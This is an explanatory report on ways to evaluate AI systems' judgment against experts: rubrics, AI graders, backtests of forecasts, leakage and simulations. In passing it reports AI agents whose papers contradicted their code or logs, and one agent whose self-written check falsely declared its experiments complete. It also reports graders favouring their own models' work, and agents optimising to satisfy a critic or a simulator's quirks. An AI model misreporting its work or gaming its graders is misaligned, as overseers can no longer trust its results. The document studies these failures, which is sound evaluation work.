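One way to cut the cost is to use a rubric, a written list of criteria that has raters answer specific questions instead of giving a general impression. Another is to use an AI grader, a model that scores work in place of a human rater. It can apply a rubric or pick the better of two pieces of work. An AI grader could score all 200 of the foundation's applications several times overnight. But its scores are a proxy for expert ratings, which are a proxy for results, so an error at either step can spoil the comparison.

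### Building and calibrating a grader

Suppose the foundation runs three-month pilots and wants an AI to grade the finished projects. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. Scientists write down what a pilot must achieve for them to count it as a success.
2. Someone turns their answers into questions that a reader can settle by looking at the work.
3. A model answers every question several times, and the majority answer counts. If the model compares pairs, it sees each pair in both orders.
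4. Scientists grade a sample of the same work without seeing the model's verdicts. The foundation then sets the pass mark so that the model passes the same share of the sample as the scientists did.
5. The foundation tries the grader on new pilots that played no part in setting the pass mark, and has scientists grade some of those too.

The last step is easy to skip because the grader already looks accurate by then. But matching the share in step 4 doesn't mean that the grader and the scientists pass the same pilots. If the scientists pass 10 pilots out of 100 and the model passes 10 different ones, their pass rates are identical, but they disagree on 20 pilots.

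### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human judges decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as completing the job at least as well as the professional's. Each judge spends about 11 minutes on a project.

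Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could satisfy it and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they asked for an overall verdict instead.

| Date | Best AI system | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

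The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of the increase came from a better test setup. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts.

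In the first round of tests, the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. But nearly every project failed, and two judges who each approved a random 3% of the projects would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues audited all the work that the judges passed, and they expected agreement to fall as AI work improved. Agreement is worth measuring again now that the best system passes on four projects in ten.

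The index leaves out jobs that require talking with the client, working in a team, or waiting to judge the result, such as raising a website's search ranking. Strategy and policy work often involves all three.

### Right order, wrong level

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its judges with an AI grader, an agent that opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set one pass mark so that the grader's overall pass rate on four older models matched the human judges' rate, then used the same grader on two newer models.

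| Models graded | Human judges passed | AI grader passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used to set the pass mark | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But it passed two to three times as much of the newer models' work as it should have.

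The newer models did more good work, but that can't explain the error. Even if the grader passed every GPT-5.5 project that the judges passed, it must also have passed at least 12% of those they rejected to reach 17.9%. For the older models, that share can't have been much above 3%. So the grader passed GPT-5.5's failures at least three times as often as the older models' failures, and no amount of data on the older models would have revealed this in advance.

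A grader only has to give better work a higher score on average to rank systems, so someone choosing between an old model and a new one could have relied on this grader. Comparing AI with humans requires an accurate estimate of how often the AI matches professionals. A firm that had decided to hand over some of its work once an AI matched professionals on 15% of projects would have gone ahead with either new model based on the grader's figures, although the true rates were 6% and 8%.

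Ranking the human alongside the AI systems doesn't avoid this problem. When a grader compares two AI systems with similar faults, its errors largely cancel. But human work has different faults, so any special leniency towards AI work counts entirely in the AI's favour.

Even the ranking of two AI models can depend on how their work is scored. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, scores the same work against written requirements and in head-to-head comparisons. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 meets more of the requirements than Claude Opus 5.5 but narrowly loses to it in the head-to-head comparisons, by 1,785 points to 1,800.

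Human grading of a random sample can correct an AI grader's overall pass rate, though combining the two may not save much human work. Suppose a grader passes 18% of 200 pieces of work, and scientists also grade a random 40 of them. The grader passed 7 of those 40, while the scientists passed only 3 of the 7 and none of the other 33. The grader's pass rate on the sample was 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 8%, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. The scientists' 40 verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 4 points, so using this grader did not improve the estimate. A grader saves human time only if it rarely disagrees with the scientists about individual pieces.

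Another approach is to build the human level into the rubric. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do, such as planning research projects, and held them to the standards expected of human work. The leading models scored 65% on average. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when people graded the work by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

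### Rubrics for research that nobody has done

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark with rubrics for scientific questions that are still open. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 ways to follow up their own papers and said what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model drafted instructions and rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires a substantial speedup on at least four, and defines how large a speedup counts.

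Each AI agent submitted a paper with its code and the logs of its experiments. To succeed, a submission had to pass every item on honesty, completeness and the scientist's conditions for success. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times. Nine agents wrote 135 submissions, and none succeeded. Of these, 114 failed at least one honesty item, most often because the paper did not match the code or its numbers contradicted the logs.

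The score of zero partly reflects the strict marking. GPT-6 Astra, also the best agent, passed 84% of the items specific to each research direction. If meeting 90% of a scientist's success conditions had been enough, 27% of its papers would have passed that part of the test, but none passed under the actual rule. Requiring every item makes sense if every item is necessary, but a single grading mistake can then fail a paper. With 50 items and a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, a perfect paper would pass only 36% of the time. Combining four gradings makes random grading errors less common. As in the shadow evaluations, there was no human control group.

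To test the grader, Lee and colleagues gave the original authors three anonymous AI papers each and split the authors' comments into separate criticisms. They then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the grader had reached the same verdict.

| What the scientist assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the grader agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
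| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The grader did the job the rubric was written for, but it missed more than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. The check also covers only faults that scientists found, so it can't show how often the grader flagged something they thought was fine.

Some of the gap came from points that are hard to write down as criteria, such as whether a paper leads the reader through its findings. The grader also missed a problem that the rubric did cover. A scientist complained that one paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items addressed this, but the grader passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several others.

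The rubrics also don't cover the choice of what to study, because the scientists had already made it, but that choice is most of what the foundation has to decide.

### Judging business strategies

In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked AI graders which of two business plans in the same industry was more likely to succeed. One study used 60 AI-written plans, and another used 60 plans that people had entered in a competition.

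Single judgments were poor. Doshi and colleagues checked how often a grader chose the same plan after the two plans swapped places. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports rates from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. Choosing at random would give 50%. In about 70% of pairs, GPT-3.5 chose the same position both times, so its choice changed from one plan to the other.

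Doshi and colleagues then combined judgments from several companies' models, using different prompts and assumed roles such as founder or investor. The combined scores correlated with human experts' scores at about 0.67 in both studies. The combined grader also had the same favourite plan as the experts in 5 of 10 industries in the first study and 4 of 10 in the second. Each industry had about six plans, so guessing would match the experts in one or two industries. Most of the improvement came from using more judgments, and varying the models and prompts added a little. Averaging removes random errors and, if each pair appears in both orders, any preference for the plan in a particular position, but it can't remove a mistake that the models share, which is also true of averaging human ratings.

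Those graders are now old. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between an AI grader's scores and the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. Comparing those two figures overstates the grader's advantage, because the average of 16 people's scores is much less noisy than one person's. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, one expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of 16 others. The AI grader's correlation is still much higher, so it may predict a panel's opinion better than a typical panel member does.

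The panel can be wrong. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared rankings of new ventures with how the ventures turned out. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, the best human's 0.45, and another expert's 0.04. This was only one tournament, but if the pattern is common, adjusting a grader until it agrees with experts could make it less accurate.

### Shared blind spots and self-preference

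The Center for AI Safety thinks its grader failed because it had the same weaknesses as the systems it was grading. Checking a freelance project requires using professional software competently to inspect the files, which AI agents still don't do reliably. One project called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader that can't operate the software reliably is likely to miss this, although it is obvious when the 3D model is opened. The automated grader for GDPval had a milder version of the problem, agreeing with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

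An agent that checks its own work is even more vulnerable to error. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but the program relied on the same schedule, so it reported that all 41 experiments were complete.

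AI graders may also favour their own work. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better human work. In a comparison between people and an AI, this error always helps the AI.

GPT-6 Astra came first in *Into the Unknown*, where it was also the grader. It may well have been the best agent. Lee and colleagues chose it as grader because, when grading the same submission four times, it gave the same overall grade every time in 86.5% of cases, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. This consistency doesn't rule out bias, because a grader that always favours its own work would also be consistent.

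A second grader from another company can help detect an AI grader's preference for its own work. Suppose a GPT grader scores GPT's work 4 points above Claude's, and a Claude grader scores GPT's work 1 point below Claude's. If the two graders otherwise have the same standards, the 5-point gap is their combined preference for their own work. This comparison can't reveal a preference that both graders share for AI work over human work, so testing for that requires human raters.

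### Training against the grader

A grader becomes less reliable when people use its scores to improve the work. Suppose an AI writes 100 versions of a proposal and the foundation keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the proposal's true quality plus an error. If quality and error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical version is better quality and the other half is error.

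Quality still improves in that example, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Training can produce a worse result because it reinforces anything that raises the score, as it would if the score were based on early citations. If confident wording or an extra section raises the score more easily than better reasoning does, scores can keep rising while quality stays the same or falls. The foundation would face the same problem if applicants could use its grader to revise their proposals until they passed.

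The Remote Labor Index may show a mild form of this. In the July tests, the agents revised their work until the AI critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, so many of the fixes were real. But agents were prompted to fix only the faults the critic detected, and an AI grader is likely to detect the same ones. The remaining faults would then mostly be ones that only people catch. This could partly explain why the grader was too generous to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although the newer models' more polished work could also explain it.

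An organisation can limit the damage by keeping its final grader separate from the one it uses for training or revision. It should also have people check the highest-scoring work, because grading errors in a system's favour are concentrated there.

### Where checking is easier than doing

AI graders are most useful when checking work takes much less skill than producing it. Mathematics is the extreme case. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries. During testing, Anthropic's newest models took 30 hours to rewrite its proof in a form that a computer program can check line by line. The result of that check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks.

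Similarly, comparing a paper's numbers with its logs is tedious but takes little scientific judgment. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took about 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the grader took 63 hours to assess them. The grader found numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85 of the 135 submissions.

The foundation could use a grader in the same way, to check every application for a budget that doesn't add up, a dataset that doesn't exist or a sample too small to answer the question. Busy reviewers miss such faults, and a scientist can quickly confirm each one. It is harder to check a decision about which sound application deserves the money, because judging whether someone chose well is about as hard as choosing.

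If the foundation let the grader reject applications by itself, it would create a new selective labels problem. Scientists should at least read a small random sample of the rejected applications each year.

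## Replaying past decisions and running simulated ones

Expert raters and AI graders usually score work before anyone knows its long-term results. For old decisions, those results are already available, so the foundation could give the AI its 200 applications from 2015, have it pick 40, and look up what happened over the next ten years. Investors and forecasters call this a backtest, which means giving a decision maker a past situation and scoring the answer against later events. It takes days instead of a decade. But the foundation would still have to decide what counts as impact, and a backtest can show what would have happened under a different decision only in special cases.

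### How a backtest works

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a backtest of 287 yes-or-no questions. It has four steps:

1. Fix a date. They used 1 July 2026 for every question.
2. Restrict the information. The AI may read only what the public could read before that date.
3. Ask for a forecast. One question was whether the first estimate of Britain's economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The AI answers with a probability.
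4. Score it against history. The statistics office published the figure on 13 August. The Brier score takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), squares it and averages over all the questions. Lower is better, and an AI that says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Step 2 uses the date when information became public. The second quarter had ended by 1 July, but the growth figure was not yet out, so the question was still fair.

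### Predicting a decision and making one

Another question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without a search tool, the models put the chance of a hold at 60% to 83%. With one, they found that the bank's committee had split at an earlier vote and that inflation was speeding up, and none put the chance above 30%. The bank raised the rate, so searching improved the forecasts.

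Now suppose the AI had been asked what the bank should do. If it recommends a rise, it ties with the committee. If it recommends a hold, there are no results to judge that recommendation by, because the bank never tried a hold.

A backtest can fully score a decision only if the decision could not have changed events. A small investor's trades barely move share prices, so the price history shows roughly what any portfolio would have earned. Most strategy and policy decisions, however, are meant to change events. Some testers instead count how often the AI agrees with what people did, but that treats the old decision as correct and penalizes the AI for every improvement. Reweighting the cases where the AI and people agree, as described earlier, works only if people sometimes chose differently in similar cases.

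The foundation has ten-year results for the 40 projects it funded in 2015, and the scores the committee gave them at the time. The AI could score the same 40 applications. The foundation could then treat both sets of scores as forecasts and check which set tracks the results better.

That comparison favours the AI. The committee picked the 40 applications it scored highest, so its scores vary little within that group. Suppose that across all 200 applications the committee's scores and the AI's each have a correlation of 0.5 with eventual impact, that their errors are unrelated, and that scores and impact follow a bell curve. Among the 40, the AI's correlation would be about 0.46 and the committee's about 0.26. If the foundation kept its scores for the rejected applications, it can apply a standard correction, but the correction assumes that scores relate to impact in the same way among unfunded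 projects.

### How later information gets in

Leakage occurs when information from after the test date reaches the system being tested, and even a small amount can ruin a backtest. An AI with no forecasting skill that remembered the answers to three in ten questions and gave a probability of 50% for the rest would have a Brier score of 0.175. That is close to the 0.173 scored by the best of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with all their search tools.

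A model replaying a past decision may remember what happened next. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff, the date at which their training data end, but found no such recall for later dates. Telling the models to respect the historical date did not prevent recall. Masking names and dates also failed, because the models could work out the company and the date from very little context.

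If a model has seen the outcome, a correct answer alone can't show whether it came from skill or memory. A model that fails a recall test may still have absorbed the outcome, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, measured memorisation is only a lower bound on what the model has absorbed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's accuracy rests on memorisation. A tester can use the result to justify discarding a backtest, but not to repair it.

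The foundation would find this hard to avoid. Deleting the applicants' names from a 2015 proposal does little if the proposal describes a method that later became famous. Even if the AI's training data doesn't mention the project, it includes information about which fields later succeeded.

Stated cutoff dates are only a rough guide to what a model's training data covers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They can't be sure that the date came from training data, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October and the exact day could have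 been a guess.

Search tools can also reveal later information, because web pages can change after their listed dates. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January to September 2024 and found a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Financial databases have the same problem. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures that investors saw.

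Even correctly dated pages can leak later information if today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then. Someone searching in 2018 would have had to find those pages among everything else written about a very large city.

A test question can reveal its own answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester gave an AI that question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could know the answer by 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

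The problem is worse when testers write the questions afterwards from news reports, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One set includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. A small language model from 2021, trained on the style of such questions and given no news, answered more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

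In tests of strategic judgment, the choice of cases is especially likely to reveal how they turned out. A manager who tests an AI on the ten most important decisions in the company's history has picked them because of their outcomes. If a test drawn from a foundation's old files includes a strange proposal from an unknown laboratory, the AI can reasonably suspect that it was included because the work later won a prize.

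Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that leaks like these inflated the published claims about AI forecasters. The leaks may also leave the ranking of AI systems unchanged if every system benefits equally. They could still bias a comparison with people in the AI systems' favor, because people who made their forecasts before the event could not have benefited from the leaks.

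### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to prevent a model from remembering the outcome is to ask only about events after its training cutoff. This limits the test to short horizons. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the deadlines fell between 2 and 184 days after the forecast date, with a median of 62. Developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, and replace them sooner, so the usable window is shrinking. Each set of questions also becomes unsuitable for new models trained on later data. Wang and colleagues therefore automate most of the question writing, so they can produce a new set for a new date.

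On its own, this remedy is useless for the foundation. Testing a model on a decision whose ten-year result is known in 2026 requires a model trained on no data from after 2016, which rules out every current language model.

To stop leaks through search, Wang and colleagues froze an archive of about 20 million English-language news pages captured before 1 July 2026, along with 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. They also let the models search the live web, with a second AI screening each page. The screener was given neither the question nor the answer, and it withheld 16% of pages because they contained later information. The researchers then had it recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, and it found only 14 that it had wrongly let through. The screening cost about $1,200.

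The models answered the same questions with each source, and with neither. In Brier scores, the results for five of the eight were:

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
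| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

The archive contains no pages from after the test date, and on average it produced about four fifths of the improvement that the models got from both sources together. Leaks through the web can therefore explain only a small part of the gain. The models also made some mistakes that they would not have made if they had remembered the results. For example, they put the chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend at 72% or higher, and it took $43.1 million.

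The test still has weaknesses. Some of the question writers could see outcomes while writing. Claude Opus 5.5, which did best without search, has training data up to June 2026, later than the others in the table. It may simply have had more recent news, which is a legitimate advantage, but Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the test.

A frozen archive also leaves out information that a forecaster would have had. This one has few pages from companies and regulators, and web search helped most on technology, health and culture, where such pages matter. An organisation's own decisions also depend on information that no archive holds, such as phone calls with referees and what the director had heard about a laboratory's finances. The test puts the AI at a disadvantage if the committee had all of that in 2015 and the AI gets only the paper file.

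Researchers can also reduce leakage through their choice of model, as *Large Language Models* (2024) argues. The strictest choice is a model trained only on text from before the test date. This is the only remedy that could work for the foundation's ten-year results, but it requires training a separate model for each date, on less text than current models have. The foundation would also be testing a different system from the one it is thinking of using. Even with such a model, developers have to watch for leakage in the later stages of training, because the people who rate the model's answers know what happened after the test date.

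A backtest at a single date can also mislead the foundation when it is choosing the best of several AI systems, because many outcomes may depend on the same event, such as an election. Adapting an example from Paleka and colleagues, suppose that every question has a two-thirds chance of yes if one party wins and a one-third chance if the other does, and that each party is equally likely to win. The best forecast is then 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. A system that always forecasts 67% scores about 0.22 if the first party wins and 0.33 if it loses, which is worse on average. But if one system always forecasts 67% and another always forecasts 33%, one of them will beat the system that forecasts 50%, whichever party wins. Testing at several dates, with different events in between, makes a system much less likely to come top through this kind of luck.

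### People remember too

If the foundation asked outside scientists to choose from the 2015 applications today, they would know which methods had worked and would probably recognise some of the teams. Given the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, asking the scientists to ignore what they know is unlikely to work any better than it did with the language models.

The human side of a backtest should therefore consist of judgments that people recorded at the time, such as the committee's 2015 scores or the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price gives a rough probability. Wang and colleagues used Polymarket prices from just under a minute before their test date for 54 of their questions. The leading models did about as well as the market with both search tools, and every model did worse without search.

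That comparison is clean but not very demanding, because it used only 54 questions and some of the markets were tiny. Of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, half attracted no more than about $10,400 each in bets over their lifetime, and one attracted only $732.

Old human forecasts can leak as well. If people published their forecasts or bet on them, the AI may find a record of this and match the humans by copying them. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market sites for this reason. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the AI the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the AI can improve on it. For the foundation, that would mean showing the AI the committee's scores and checking whether it can find mistakes in them.

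Most organisations have few usable records of this kind. Minutes tend to include the decision and a reason for it, but seldom a probability or anything about the options not chosen.

### Simulations, where both options can run

In a simulation, testers can take one option, record the result, then go back and take the other. This gives them both Y(1) and Y(0) for a single case, which is impossible with real records. They can also repeat each option until luck averages out. Suppose an empire in a strategy game survives in 60 of 100 runs with a river by its capital and in 45 of 100 without one. The river raises the survival rate by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 7 points. With 10,000 runs of each option, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

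IARPA, the research branch of the US intelligence agencies, built a programme called FOCUS around this idea. Analysts regularly claim that events would have gone differently if somebody had acted differently, and they draw lessons from these claims. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had measured how accurate the claims are.

Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which four teams competed. One setting was Civilization V, a computer game about building rival empires, with the computer playing every side. For one question, the teams got a 57-page report on 500 turns of a game in which the Inca had become the strongest power, and had to say how the game would have gone if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The organisers knew the average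 effect because they had rerun the game many times with that change.

One team consisted of 30 "superforecasters", people who had been among the most accurate 2% in earlier tournaments on world events. They answered 100 such questions over a year, in Civilization V and three other simulations, including one of a pandemic on an imaginary island.

| Team | Who took part | Accuracy compared with the students |
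|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Screened members of the public, following an eight-step method | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | A research firm's team | About the same |
| Control group | Students of intelligence analysis | – |

Some people are better at what-if questions than others, and the same people did well in simulations as different as a pandemic and a form of chess. The round's results don't show how much of their success came from talent and how much from method, because Good Judgment picked its members for their track records and Raytheon BBN screened its volunteers with tests.

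In a later experiment in the same programme, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*) had teams of three spend 12 hours on 18 what-if questions, then tried different ways of combining the members' answers. Counting each person's early forecast as well as the final one helped most. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about the factual outcomes made the combined answers slightly worse than weighting everyone equally. The difference was tiny and may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a good backtest score, which measures accuracy about factual outcomes, carries over to counterfactual ones.

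### AI systems in a simulated world

All four teams in FOCUS were human. Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters, later helped to build a similar test for AI, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events up to 210 turns later. To ask a what-if question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and let the copy run.

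Nine models from 2025 had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313 on ordinary forecasts, so some did worse than if they had forecast 50% every time. Misreading the report didn't cause the poor forecasts, since the models answered questions about turn 60 almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues told the nine models about a change to the game, their forecasts for the altered game improved on average. But the score of a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, worsened from about 0.17 to 0.36 when it was told that a country had become a republic, so it had reacted to the news but drawn the wrong conclusions.

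Ten people from the general public tried 24 of the questions about quantities, such as how many cities a country would have. Even their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The models answered a larger set of questions, so these results don't directly compare people with AI. The ten people also had none of the experience or practice games that the superforecasters had.

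To compare their decisions, a person and an AI would have to play the same role, for example by each running the same simulated company from the same starting point. By the formula for field trials, detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations takes 393 games on each side. An AI can play that many overnight, but people would need almost 1,600 hours at four hours a game. If both sides face the same random events, and those events cause half of the variation in results, 197 pairs of games are enough.

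### Winning by the rules of the game

A simulator follows rules its designer wrote, so winning may only show who understood those rules best. Suppose a simulated firm sells 100 units for $10 each, at a cost of $5 each, and makes a profit of $500. The designer assumes that cutting the price to $9 raises sales by 30%, which lifts the profit to $520. An AI that discovers this will cut the price and win. In a real market, competitors might cut their prices too, so that sales rise by only 5% and the profit falls to $420. A cautious executive who kept the price at $10 because they correctly expected a price war in the real market would lose the simulation.

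The same would happen in a simulated foundation. Its designers would need a rule for how proposals turn into impact, but nobody knows the true one. If they let early citations raise later impact, the AI that funds crowded topics would score best.

AI systems have an advantage in simulations that may not carry over to real work. They can play a simulator thousands of times and keep whatever works, including quirks that the designers never noticed, while people get a few tries. Even in FOCUS, the teams could run 50 practice games of Civilization V, and Karger began by calculating how often each outcome had occurred in them. Starting from base rates is good practice anywhere, but people making strategic decisions can rarely consult 50 earlier runs of the same situation.

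The pandemic questions in FOCUS show how hard it can be to tell skill from familiarity with the simulator. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the superforecasters made their own predictions, which were far less accurate than the team's. This may be because careful generalists reason better about epidemics. It may also be because Karger had fitted a model to data from the simulator, or because the epidemiologists, who were there to answer questions, put in less work. Quartz also quotes the psychologist Don Moore, who doubts that forecasting skill transfers so easily between settings.

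There is some evidence that simulator scores are related to real-world performance. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between scores in Freeciv and scores on questions about real events. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 at 150 turns. Freeciv scores correlated about as strongly with a general index of AI ability, so the link may only reflect general ability. Freeciv's computer opponents also follow fixed rules and don't adapt as human rivals do.

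An organisation can check how much a result depends on the simulation's rules by changing them. In the price example, it could run the game again with competitors who match every cut, then with competitors who match only some. If the AI beats the executives in every version, the designer's guess about competitors doesn't explain its lead. If it wins only when competitors keep their prices unchanged, the organisation has to find out how real competitors behave from evidence outside the simulator.

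## Forecasting scores as evidence about decisions

Choosing between strategies or research projects involves predicting what each would lead to, so an organisation could test the predictions instead of the choices. Unlike open-ended tasks, forecasting questions have a criterion that everyone accepts. Leakage isn't a problem either if people and AI systems answer before the events happen.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about the most basic facts of the cold war. He collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who did much better. AI systems now answer the same kinds of question, and in 2026 the best of them roughly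 caught up with the best human forecasters. It is less clear how much these results help the foundation decide whether people or AI should choose its grants.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score from the backtests is the average of (q − y)² over all questions, where q is the forecaster's stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster really believes that the probability is p but is free to state any q. The score they should expect is

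p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

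Not every reasonable-looking score works this way. If the penalty were the plain gap between q and y, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the score that depends only on the question. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses, but about 0.01 on events with a 1% chance. Comparing forecasters who answered different questions therefore requires adjusting for difficulty, and the main dispute about AI forecasting is partly about that adjustment.

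### Level with the best people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, has two kinds of questions. "Dataset" questions ask for the value of a published series, such as a share price, on a given date, and "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The test converts the Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100.

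The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, preliminary results showed 17 entries ranking above the superforecasters.

"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. By October, Harford reported an overall index of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would score 68.9, so even the leaders are far from perfect.

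Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs live contests between AI bots and professionals, ten of its best human forecasters. In spring 2026 both sides answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the ten-bot team based on its results on other questions. Each team's answer combined its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

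Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper. On yes-or-no questions, the gap in points depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. The last column below gives a single case that would produce each gap.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots gave it |
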